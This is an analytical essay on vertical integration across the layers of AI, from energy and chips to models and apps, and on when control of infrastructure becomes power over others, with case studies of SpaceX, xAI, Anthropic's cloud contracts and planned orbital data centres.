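# Vertical integration of AI models, compute and infrastructure as a route to concentrated power

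## What it means to own several layers of AI

Artificial intelligence services such as chatbots depend on several layers of physical and digital systems. Power stations supply electricity, data centres house the chips that do the calculating, cables and satellites carry the data, and software companies build the models and the applications that people see. In *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, Huang (2026), writing as head of the chip designer Nvidia, counts five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He includes networking in infrastructure, along with land, buildings and cooling. It makes more sense to split infrastructure into data centres and networks, for a total of six layers, because a company can own the link to the user without owning a data centre, or vice versa.

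Some companies own one layer of AI, while others own several. The leading example of the second kind is the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI and the social network X in 2026. Economists call it vertical integration when one company owns successive layers, so that one supplies the next. Carmakers and oil companies have done this for a century, often without harming anyone. In AI, it raises the questions of what an owner of several layers can do that an owner of one cannot, and who can stop that owner.

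### One question, from the phone to the chip and back

Suppose someone types a question into a chatbot app on their phone. The app is part of the application layer. The app's owner decides what the user sees, what hidden instructions the app sends with the question, and which model receives it. Some app companies own their model, and many rent one from another company.

The question then leaves the phone by radio, cable or satellite. This is the network layer, and its owner is typically a telephone company, a broadband provider or a satellite operator. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a first-hand account of the rest of the route for one large service, Google's Gemini. The question crosses outside networks to the edge of Google's own network, and Google's data-centre network then carries it to what the paper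 calls an AI computer. This is a tray with an ordinary processor and memory, connected to one or more trays of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic that AI needs. Google keeps more of these machines idle to cover breakdowns and surges in traffic.

The building around the machines is the data-centre layer. Its owner may be the AI developer or a company that rents out computers over the internet, known as a cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The owner also provides cooling and power conversion, which at Google add roughly a tenth to the electricity the machines draw. The electricity comes from the energy layer, whose owners are mostly power companies.

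The chips have a supply chain of their own. Nvidia, AMD and others design them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures many of them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) places these companies far upstream. A company is upstream of another if it provides something the other needs for its AI work, and the recipient is downstream. The terms are relative, so a cloud company is downstream of Nvidia but upstream of the chatbot maker that rents its machines.

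The model runs on the accelerators. It is a very large set of numbers used to turn one piece of text into another. The machine cuts the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and processes them together. Then it generates the answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text before calculating the next. The finished answer goes back through the data-centre network, the outside network and the app, usually within seconds.

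A single exchange of this kind uses very little energy. Elsworth and colleagues put the median Gemini text question at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. Heavier uses demand much more from the lower layers. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of energy estimates, lists 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, about 14 times that for an answer with long written-out reasoning, and 440 times that for one task given to a coding agent, a model that works through many steps by itself.

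Google's engineers excluded the user's device and the outside network from their measurement, on the grounds that Google does not control how those operate. The boundary they drew also roughly outlines an integrated company. In this account, Google runs everything that handles a user's question once it reaches the edge of Google's network, including the data centre, the machines, the model and the app.

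### Training a model and running it

The journey above is running a model, which engineers also call inference or serving. Training comes earlier. The developer starts with a model whose numbers are random and feeds it enormous amounts of text. The machines compare the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and after each batch they adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working together. Further rounds, with example answers and graded tasks, shape how the model behaves. The result is a file, and anyone who has it and suitable chips can run the model.

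Training AI models and running them both require processing capacity, or compute. A developer that loses its compute during training cannot finish its next model, while one that loses it afterwards still has a model but cannot serve it to customers. Akimitsu (2026) also notes in passing in *Artificial Intelligence*, an economic study of the supply chain, that a trained model is of little use without compute.

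Spending on compute is highest for frontier models, which are among the most capable available at the time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A company in that position depends on its compute supplier about as much as on its customers.

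### Vertical integration and horizontal concentration

Vertical integration differs from horizontal concentration, in which a few companies hold most of a single layer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) gives a historical example of each. The big American carmakers of the mid-20th century each managed their own supply chain and still competed with one another. Carnegie Steel expanded across one stage of production until it dominated it.

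Vertical integration and concentration can each exist without the other. Suppose a country has ten AI companies, and each owns one data centre, trains one model in it and sells one chatbot. Each has a tenth of the country's data-centre capacity and a tenth of its chatbot users. All ten are vertically integrated, but no layer is concentrated, so a customer who dislikes one company has nine others to choose from.

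Under a different ownership pattern, one company holds 90% of the data-centre capacity, another holds 10%, and neither makes models. Ten independent developers rent machines from them and share the chatbot market equally. No company is vertically integrated, yet the data-centre layer is close to a monopoly, and its main owner can largely set the prices all ten developers pay.

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000, and a complete monopoly scores 10,000. US agencies treat any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In the invented country's second version, data centres score 8,200 (90² plus 10²) and chatbots score 1,000.

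Suppose the dominant data-centre company then buys one of the ten developers. Both scores stay the same, because no company's share of either layer has changed. But the other nine developers now rent most of their machines from a competitor, which has gained a reason to serve them badly or refuse to serve them. Economists call this practice foreclosure. An index that measures one layer at a time does not capture this change, so evidence about competition within a layer is only part of what is needed to assess a company's power.

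The layers of AI closest to the user are the least concentrated, according to Akimitsu's HHI figures. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both under the American threshold. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, scores 4,174. The advanced packaging that joins chip components scores 8,100, and the printing of the finest circuits, for which ASML is the only supplier of machines, scores 10,000.

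Cen and colleagues found models more concentrated than Akimitsu did. They collected publicly reported relationships among thousands of organisations and found that compute and hardware were the most concentrated part of the network, followed by models and then data. However, their measure counts reported deals rather than sales or users, so a company that signs many agreements and attracts a lot of press counts for more than its market share would justify. They also began their search from 36 model developers, which skews the coverage towards them. Akimitsu's figures are the better guide to market shares. In both studies, hardware is more concentrated than models.

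Hopkins and colleagues use a hypothetical hospital to show what changes when one company owns several layers of AI. The hospital uses one model to transcribe doctors' dictation into patient records and another to estimate from those records which patients risk sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An update makes the transcription model worse at certain medical terms when doctors with some accents say them, and the sepsis estimates go wrong as a result. If one company owns the records system and both models, it can trace and repair the fault without asking anyone's permission. But the hospital is worse off, because it cannot replace only the faulty part or independently check where the error started, and the company can blame the way the hospital set things up. If a separate company runs the records system, that company sees what goes in and out of each model and can raise the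 alarm. The example is invented and measures nothing, but it is plausible that single ownership speeds up repairs and gives everyone outside the company less leverage.

### Ownership, exclusive contracts and minority stakes

Companies can join layers more or less tightly, and outright ownership is the tightest form. A company that owns both a data centre and a model can immediately decide which of its own projects gets the machines, and no outside party can use a contract to object.

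Owning several layers can also make ordinary economic sense. In 1950 the economist Joseph Spengler showed that when two monopolies sit one above the other in a supply chain, each adds its own profit margin, so the final customer pays more than a single merged company would charge. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a related trade-off for a company that adapts a model for a practical use. If that company merges with the model's developer, the internal licence fee disappears and adapting the model becomes more profitable. But the merged company also gives up the freedom to switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt, which can hurt it if its own model falls behind. The paper's example of such a merger is Databricks, a data-software company that bought the model-training company MosaicML in 2023.

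A long exclusive contract can tie two layers together for years while each keeps its own owner, but the tie is less secure than ownership because the parties can renegotiate it. The best-known example in AI joined Microsoft's cloud to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) traces the arrangement to Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. In April 2026 the two companies loosened it. Under the new terms, which Microsoft published, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, normally gets new products on its cloud first, and keeps a licence to OpenAI's models, now non-exclusive, until 2032.

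The loosest of these ties is a minority stake combined with a supply deal, which appears to give the investor little power. Amazon and Google together owned about 28% of Anthropic after its stock-market listing in November 2026, as Lichtenberg reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (2026). Both rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI of their own. Their stakes give them almost no formal say. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, its business partners mainly hold shares that carry no votes except where the law requires them.

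The supply contracts bind Anthropic to its cloud suppliers far more firmly than their shares in it do. Under the prospectus terms described in Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic must spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Microsoft, which also owns shares, has a similar agreement worth at least $44.9 billion. Anthropic also reaches many of its customers through these companies. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of its revenue came through their online marketplaces, which bill the customers and pass the money on after fees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). According to Forlini, Anthropic warned investors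 that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it orders.

Anthropic is still not captive to its suppliers, because it buys from several that compete with each other and has built software that spreads its work across four families of chips. It has also begun to lease data-centre capacity from partners who run the sites for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. These leases take it partly into the data-centre layer, though it does not own the buildings.

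A contract's length and cancellation terms can matter as much as its size. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX into 2029, which is more than its minimum commitment to Google. But once the initial periods end, in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic could stop paying early but could also lose the capacity.

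## How control of infrastructure becomes power over others

A supplier that can cancel a contract on 90 days' notice has power over its customer even if it never cancels, because the customer knows what it would lose and has a reason to keep the supplier happy. Social scientists studied this kind of power long before AI companies existed, mostly in governments, banks and oil companies. Their theories help explain when running a system that other people rely on gives the owner power over them rather than just an income.

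### Giving orders and carrying them out

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory.

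A ruler can have a great deal of one and little of the other. A despot can order an execution on a whim, but only if the victim is within reach. Mann estimates that an army in the ancient Near East could march about 60 to 75 miles without support, so emperors with almost unlimited authority had to govern distant provinces through local notables. In a modern democracy, leaders cannot kill or expropriate their opponents, yet the state can tax wages at source and enforce a decision almost anywhere within a day. Combining high and low levels of each kind of power gives four types of state:

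| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal, such as medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic, such as modern capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial, such as Rome or Assyria | Authoritarian, a type that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to |

In the bureaucratic type, groups outside the state largely decide what it does, and its officials carry out those decisions. Running far-reaching infrastructure therefore does not by itself put the operator in charge. The same two questions apply to a company: how far do its systems reach into other people's lives, and who has to agree before the owner uses them? For a company, infrastructural power means power that comes from running systems others depend on. The owner can exercise it through those systems without giving orders.

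Mann also explains how a useful service can become a means of domination, in a sequence he calls "First function, then exploitation". People hand resources to a central body because it does something they cannot do for themselves. If they lose control of that body, those who run it can use the resources against them. In early Rome, for instance, conquest put new wealth in the hands of the central command, which became more independent of the groups that had set it in motion.

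Control of infrastructure does not always lead to power over others. Many early societies took care to stop their war leaders from becoming permanent rulers. Techniques also spread to people outside the group that first used them. Writing began in Mesopotamian temple storehouses, where officials used it to record who owned and owed what, but simpler alphabets later gave traders and village priests the same tool, and their power came to rival that of the empires.

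An owner can also influence people without asking them for anything. *States and Markets* (Strange, 1988) calls this structural power, the power to decide how things are done and so to change which options others have and the consequences of each. Relational power, by contrast, is the power to get another party to do something it would not otherwise do, as Germany did in 1940 when it made neutral Sweden let German troops through. Structural power comes from control over security, production, credit or knowledge, and companies can hold it as well as states. Strange's everyday example is parents who promise their son a bicycle if he studies hard. He can still go out and play, but their control of the family budget lets them add a reward for studying.

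A cloud company that offers developers a discount for using its own chips similarly changes their options without giving an order, and the developers may be glad of the offer. The concept's ability to cover such cases is both a strength and a weakness. Every price changes somebody's options, so a further criterion is needed to distinguish power from ordinary business.

### Why networks give some owners more power than others

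Control of infrastructure becomes power over others partly because of the shape of the network. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes networks as nodes, which may be computers, banks or other organisations, and the ties between them. Some nodes become hubs with far more ties than the rest, because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many connections and many services become more useful as more people join. To displace a hub, a challenger needs to offer a better service and persuade many users to move at about the same time.

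Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative whose messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it connected about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted a more efficient replacement for telegrams and telex, and its dominance was a side effect.

Whoever controls a hub gains two powers over those who use it. The first is surveillance. Because traffic has to pass through the hub, its controller can learn who is dealing with whom. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. The second is the chokepoint effect, the ability to cut others off or penalise their use of the hub. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, its renewed sanctions applied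 even to foreign companies with no American presence. The sanctions were effective largely because those companies needed the global financial network, in which the United States is central.

In this theory, states use hubs built by companies to gain power over others. To do this, a state needs legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. In 2019 the United States and its allies, acting together, could use SWIFT both to watch others and to block their access. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut off another country.

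Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term more broadly, so that any "actor", including a company, can exploit its position in a network. This extension is reasonable because a company that runs a hub already has the access that a government would have to demand. Its engineers can often see which account is using the system and can close that account, although law and contracts may forbid them to do so.

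### When one person controls the infrastructure

It also matters who has the final say inside the company that runs a hub. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025) argues that one founder or a very small group often has the final say at the largest technology companies. She traces these founders' power to the design of corporate law and to the infrastructural functions of their companies.

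The legal part rests mainly on dual-class shares, where some shares carry more votes than others. This lets founders sell most of a company and still hold more than half the votes. Lawyers first developed the structure for closely held companies in fields such as publishing. In the 1980s companies used it to fend off hostile takeovers, and around 2000 technology start-ups adopted it to keep their founders in charge. Elon Musk controls SpaceX through dual-class shares.

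According to Cohen, this breaks an old bargain that required companies to become more accountable as they grew. Other shareholders cannot remove the founder, and most are content with their profits. American law also rarely makes executives personally liable for their companies' regulatory violations, so the company usually pays the fine. As a result, one person comes close to making the company's important decisions alone.

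These companies' power is partly infrastructural, because government agencies, multinationals, schools and news organisations use their software and store data on their machines. These systems also shape what users can do and give their owners detailed, constantly updated information about users' activities. Cohen argues that the industrial tycoons of the late 19th century had neither this combination nor its worldwide reach.

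She calls the founders oligarchs, which the political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines as people with enormous material resources that they can use to defend or increase their wealth and exclusive position. The founders do not fit neatly into any of Winters's historical types. They rule their own companies much as sultans would, but they also hold board meetings, file disclosures and pay taxes "after a fashion", and have no standing armies.

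Cohen supports the claim about founder control with company-by-company evidence, including exceptions. Apple's founders diluted their holdings before the company went public, and an independent board controls OpenAI. Many companies with powerful founders fail. Dual-class shares are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for running important infrastructure, but they reduce how many people must agree before the owner uses it. Cohen offers no comparable evidence for her further claim that these founders can wreck economies and sway elections.

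In a dual-class company, a few insiders decide and everyone else accepts the results. The most ambitious claim in Cohen's article is that the founders' projects extend this division into government and daily life, across national borders and "down into the computing stack", the layers of hardware and software beneath an application. She also expects this to narrow the futures societies can choose from.

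Governments already rely heavily on private companies for computing, data storage and software. If AI agents replace civil servants, the companies that own the agents and the machines will gain a say in how public work gets done. Cohen treats the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project associated with Musk, as an early move in this direction. Scientific research also increasingly needs computing facilities that only the largest technology companies can easily supply, which gives those companies influence over which research happens. Cohen foresees a society in which a privileged few enjoy the convenience, the owners of the essential systems make the decisions, and ordinary people do the low-level work of keeping the data flowing.

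Cohen's evidence that the founders share a programme is weaker. It consists largely of public statements, and she concedes that the founders' visions do not match perfectly. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes established institutions as an enemy. But she also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that society and technology should evolve together with close feedback and correction, which is hard to read as hostility to democracy. She calls the article's theory speculative. But the mechanism does not depend on a shared ideology, because an agency that runs its work on one company's model depends on that company whatever its founder believes.

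### Four conditions for infrastructural power

Taken together, these theories suggest four conditions under which running a system gives its owner substantial power over the people who use it.

1. **Others depend on the system.** They would suffer serious harm without it. This is the "function" in Mann's sequence.
2. **Substitutes are slow or costly.** Users cannot quickly move elsewhere or build their own, because of the lock-in that Farrell and Newman describe.
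3. **The owner can discriminate between users.** It can cut off, slow down, overcharge or favour one user while serving the rest.
4. **Nobody can overrule the owner.** No regulator, court, board or group of users can reverse the decision in time. This corresponds to the loss of control that turns function into exploitation.

An infrastructure owner has more power over its customers if it can cut off one while still serving the others. An owner that could only switch off the whole system would have to give up all its income to punish one customer, so few people would believe the threat. To single out a customer, the owner must also know who its users are, so surveillance makes a chokepoint more useful.

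All four conditions are matters of degree and can differ between users. Anthropic has weakened the second condition by spreading its work across competing suppliers and several kinds of chip. A smaller developer that has built everything around one cloud may be unable to do that.

Suppose a town gets its electricity from one publicly regulated grid company. Homes, shops and the hospital depend on it, and nobody is going to build a second set of power lines, so the first two conditions hold almost completely. The company is technically able to disconnect a single building. But the regulator sets its prices, requires it to serve everyone on published terms and allows disconnection only for listed reasons, such as unpaid bills after a warning. A customer it disconnects unfairly can get an order for reconnection. These rules leave the company little freedom to exploit its customers, even though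 they depend on it.

That protection has to work quickly. If the hospital's generator has fuel for three days, an order that takes two months to take effect won't protect it. Regulation limits the grid company's power but doesn't remove it, partly because the company knows more about its costs and faults than the regulator does and can use that knowledge to argue for higher prices.

Suppose a remote district's only fast connection comes from a private satellite network. Clinics, shops and the police all use it, and laying a cable would take two years. The company can switch off any terminal, its contract lets it end service for any reason, and no regulator covers it, so all four conditions hold. If the company also sells an AI model for medical records, it can offer clinics a faster connection for adopting the model. A clinic manager may agree even if no one mentions disconnection. The company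 would then be using control over one layer to gain something in another, which is called cross-layer leverage.

Changing any one of the conditions would weaken the company's position. If the cable already existed, the clinic could switch. If the company sold capacity in bulk to a local cooperative and could not tell the clinic's traffic from a shop's, it could cut off the clinic only by cutting off the whole district. If a court could order equal treatment within a day, the clinic would have little reason to give in to a threat. If the clinic used the connection only for occasional software updates, it could wait for the cable.

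The fourth condition changed during SWIFT's history. When the French postal service, La Poste, sought access for its banking business, SWIFT refused because La Poste was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopoly position, and the Commission treated it much like a public utility. SWIFT agreed to change its membership rules, which reduced its freedom to turn applicants away. More institutions then joined, and dependence on the network grew.

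### Companies are not states

Mann's essay contains an objection to applying his theory to companies. He points out that General Motors controls how its cars get made and affects the economic prospects of its workers, shareholders and customers, but does not rule the territory around Detroit. A state's independence comes from three things: society needs it, it performs many functions for groups that it can play off against one another, and its authority covers a whole territory. An AI company lacks territorial authority. Society may need it, though, and owning several layers gives it more of the second source of independence, because it deals with the same people as supplier, competitor and customer.

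A vertically integrated AI company is not a state, but the mechanism Mann described for states may still apply to it, because he found virtually no technique of power that belongs only to states. He also described feudal lords who took over courts and military levies from weak rulers and became small states. A company that provides one service bears little resemblance to those lords, but the comparison becomes more relevant as the company takes on public functions.

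Companies also lack armies and courts. Strange accepts that military force prevails in the last resort, but notes that most decisions are made before that point. A company can close an account, for example, without violence. The lack of force still makes a large difference, because a company cannot imprison or conscript people, and anyone who can manage without its service can refuse its terms. The company also relies on the state to protect its property and enforce its contracts. Without force, control of infrastructure is mainly the power to exclude people, and it is strongest over those who cannot manage without the service.

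Another reply is that suppliers also depend on their customers. Liberal scholars of international relations have long argued that trade makes countries depend on each other, and the same applies to companies, since a supplier that cuts off a customer loses that customer's money. How much this restrains the supplier depends on the customer's share of its revenue. If a network has a thousand equal customers, cutting off one costs it 0.1% of its revenue, while the customer may lose its whole connection. A customer that provides a third of the revenue is much safer.

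Fear of depending on a private chokepoint can also lead users to build an effective alternative. SWIFT began partly because European banks and American competitors of First National City Bank, now Citibank, did not want to depend on that bank's proprietary messaging system. But they acted while the market was still young, and SWIFT later became a hub itself.

The most serious objection is that states can regulate companies or seize their assets. The European Commission's action against SWIFT shows that regulation can work. Seizure is harder, as Strange illustrates with the oil companies of the 1950s and 1960s. Oil-producing governments had legal authority over their territory, but they needed the companies' royalties, and Iran's experience in 1951 suggested that most of them would lose too much by expelling the companies. They could not challenge the companies, even partially, until they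 had learned the business and built up money of their own. A government that seized a data centre today would face a similar problem. It might keep the existing service running with the machines and a copy of the model, but it would still need engineers, replacement chips and, before long, a newer model.

Regulators can also hesitate to act against a company whose services their own government needs. Cohen argues that this dependence encourages private bargaining and lenient enforcement. Dependence is a plausible reason for weak regulation, but it does not make regulation impossible, and a large state that keeps its own expertise and uses several suppliers has much more bargaining power.

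The objection is therefore strongest for the company's home government and for large markets such as the European Union. Even there, a state that can overrule the owner may take over the chokepoint and use it, as the United States has done with financial networks. Other countries may have no authority over the hub. A small country whose clinics rely on a foreign company's network can fine a local subsidiary, if there is one, but it may have no practical way to make the company reconnect the clinics before patients are harmed.

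## Which companies own which layers

SpaceX runs a satellite network with customers in 164 countries, territories and other markets. Since February 2026 it has also owned some of the world's largest AI data centres, the Grok models and the social network X. Google owns a different set of layers and, satellites aside, may be more vertically integrated than SpaceX.

### How SpaceX came to own so many layers

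SpaceX started in 2002 as a rocket company. Its reusable rockets made it affordable to launch thousands of its own satellites, and in 2020 it began selling internet access through them as Starlink. Elon Musk founded xAI separately in 2023 to build Grok, and in March 2025 xAI acquired X, formerly Twitter. SpaceX then acquired xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of its prospectus from 1 June, describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk already controlled the companies involved.

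The stock-market listing followed on 12 June. It was the largest in history at that point and valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026).

SpaceX's next purchase began as a supply deal with Cursor, which makes a tool for writing software with AI. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to provide Cursor with computing capacity and obtained an option to buy the company for $60 billion. SpaceX would have owed $10 billion in fees if it had not exercised the option. According to the prospectus, Cursor needed computing capacity, and its records of what programmers ask for, reject and revise could help train Grok. SpaceX (2026) announced the purchase with its second-quarter results, and by the third quarter Cursor was contributing to its revenue.

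### Two chains under one owner

SpaceX says in its prospectus that it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit each year since 2023. That figure includes its own satellites, so it is a better measure of launch capacity than of sales. In the third quarter of 2026, 23 of its 35 launches were for its own use, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Outside customers also depend on its rockets. In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy national-security missions in the main US military launch programme, and all five American crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station.

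At the end of March 2026, SpaceX had about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit, which it estimated to be 75% of all active manoeuvrable satellites. The network had 10.3 million subscriptions, and about 650 of the satellites connected directly to ordinary mobile phones in about 30 countries. By the end of September, Starlink had 13.6 million consumer subscriptions.

SpaceX's two main data-centre complexes, Colossus and Colossus II, together provide about one gigawatt of computing power. In its prospectus, SpaceX says it believes they are the largest AI training clusters on Earth. It also reports that the first part of Colossus took 122 days to bring online, against an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The comparison favours SpaceX because Colossus went into an existing factory building, while the benchmark is for construction on empty land. Still, this speed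 is an advantage when developers are short of compute.

Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users at the end of March, but only 117 million of those used Grok's AI features. Both figures count accounts, which may include bots under the prospectus's definition. X also supplies Grok with a live stream of about 350 million posts a day.

SpaceX owns two largely separate integrated chains, though it describes them as one vertically integrated company. In one, rockets launch satellites that deliver broadband. In the other, data centres train and run Grok, which reaches people through X and other applications. Most of those people connect over other companies' networks rather than Starlink. Even if four people had shared each Starlink subscription in March and all of them had used X, they would have made up less than 8% of the 550 million users.

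SpaceX owns both a network and a model, but neither yet supplies the other on a large scale. It could link them commercially, for example by bundling subscriptions, but the biggest plan for joining them is to put data centres in orbit.

### Where the money for AI comes from

A company with several layers can use profits from one to build up another, which a rival with only one layer cannot do. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* calls Starlink "the cash machine funding everything else". SpaceX's accounts for 2025, in billions of dollars, only partly bear this out:

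| Segment | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets) | 4.1 | −0.7 | 3.8 |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink) | 11.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| AI (including X) | 3.2 | −6.4 | 12.7 |
| **Total** | 18.7 | −2.6 | 20.7 |

A segment's adjusted earnings leave out depreciation and some other costs. Subtracting its capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as satellites and data centres, shows roughly what it had left. Connectivity earned $7.2 billion on this measure and invested $4.2 billion, leaving about $3 billion. The rocket business fell $3.2 billion short, which would have used up that whole surplus. AI fell short by another $14 billion, which had to come from investors, loans or savings.

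The 2025 figures also combine companies that were still separate, because SpaceX restated its past accounts after the merger as if it had owned xAI and X all along. The table therefore shows what the combined company's accounts would have looked like in 2025. It does not record payments from Starlink to xAI.

The rocket business is a clearer case of one layer supporting others. It lost $0.7 billion after spending $3 billion on research and development for Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket. Starship is meant to launch the next generation of Starlink satellites and eventually the orbital data centres, so the rocket business is bearing a cost that could benefit the other two businesses. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Starlink already gains from SpaceX's rockets. The three segments' revenues add up exactly to the company's total, which means they include only sales to outside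 customers and don't show a price for launching SpaceX's own satellites that a competing satellite operator could compare with what it pays.

By the third quarter of 2026, AI had become SpaceX's largest segment by revenue. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue of $7.56 billion for AI, $5.25 billion for connectivity and $1.77 billion for space, a total of $14.58 billion. The AI and connectivity figures match those EconoTimes took from the company's filing. AI revenue had been $0.8 billion a year earlier.

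Connectivity accounted for $2.37 billion of SpaceX's $2.79 billion operating profit, leaving about $0.4 billion for AI and rockets combined. Those two businesses had together lost $7 billion in 2025. SpaceX attributed the growth in AI revenue mainly to new cloud contracts, Cursor and wider use of Grok. Advertising, X's traditional business, brought in only $0.54 billion. Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with Grok, are among the tenants of SpaceX's data centres, and their rent helps pay for the computers.

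Even so, the AI segment was far from paying for its own expansion. It accounted for $16.4 billion of the company's $19.6 billion in capital spending that quarter, more than SpaceX received from all its customers. Starlink's operating profit would have covered about a seventh of that. Gerut reports that analysts expect SpaceX's yearly capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028, and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029.

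Starlink's profits still matter because lenders will more readily finance a company with a large, growing and profitable business than a loss-making AI developer on its own. Ordinary shareholders cannot outvote Musk, but he is constrained by his need for investors to keep buying SpaceX's shares or bonds. Fortune (2026) reported that the shares fell more than 7% after SpaceX disclosed its second-quarter spending, having already lost about half their value since their June peak.

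### The chips SpaceX does not make

SpaceX's most obvious gap is in AI chips. Its data centres run on Nvidia accelerators, and its prospectus warns that a shortage of AI processors would materially harm the business. SpaceX has designed chips for its Starlink satellites, but it still has to buy AI accelerators.

SpaceX plans to make chips through Terafab, a project it announced with Tesla in March 2026 and that Intel joined in April. The long-term goal is to produce one terawatt of computing hardware a year, about a thousand times the combined power of Colossus and Colossus II. At the time of the prospectus, SpaceX and Tesla had agreed only on a general framework, with no specific project, timetable or budget. Chip factories take years to build and longer to run well, and even Intel, with decades of experience, has struggled to keep up with TSMC. For now, SpaceX is a very large but otherwise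 ordinary customer of Nvidia.

### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX wants to put AI chips on solar-powered satellites. They would orbit in almost constant sunlight, where the company estimates that a solar panel produces more than five times as much energy as one of the same size on the ground. SpaceX expects the satellites mostly to run models for users, with Starlink carrying the questions and answers. It expects to begin deploying them "as early as 2028".

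In November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the United States, authorised SpaceX to launch up to one million data centre satellites under the name Starmind. SpaceX had just over 11,000 satellites in orbit at the time. Slashdot's *SpaceX Wins FCC Approval To Deploy 1 Million Orbital Data Center Satellites* (2026) lists Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society among the opponents. SpaceX must put the first satellite in orbit by November 2033 and complete the constellation by November 2040, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds interim deadlines of 10% by 2035 and half by November 2038, but notes that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all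 one million.

The licence removes a legal obstacle, but engineering obstacles remain, the first of which is getting enough mass into orbit. SpaceX's stated goal is to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing power a year, at 100 kilowatts per tonne of satellite, which would mean launching a million tonnes a year. By March 2026 it had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total. The current version of Starship, which should carry 100 tonnes, would have to fly 10,000 times a year, or about 27 times a day. It flew its first paying mission in the third quarter of 2026, carrying 26 Starlink satellites.

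The weight target is also demanding. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips on Earth draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, which is over the limit even without solar panels. A satellite could omit the rack's heavy steel frame, but it would need about 250 square metres of solar panels to generate 100 kilowatts, assuming they convert 30% of sunlight into electricity.

Heat is another difficulty, because space has no air or water to carry it away and a satellite can only radiate it. A perfectly black surface at 60°C radiates about 700 watts per square metre. To get rid of 100 kilowatts, a satellite would need a panel of at least 70 square metres that radiates from both sides. It would need more because the panel also absorbs some heat from the Sun and the Earth. A panel this large is physically possible, though it adds weight. It helps explain why Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights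 SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites' size as 70 to 75 metres.

Repairs are also harder in orbit, where a technician can't simply replace a broken chip. SpaceX plans to weed out weak hardware by testing it on Earth and to shift work to other satellites when something fails, so it would have to launch spare capacity. Collisions are another risk. Starlink satellites already made more than 1,000 automatic avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025, and Starmind could add up to a hundred times as many satellites as Starlink had then.

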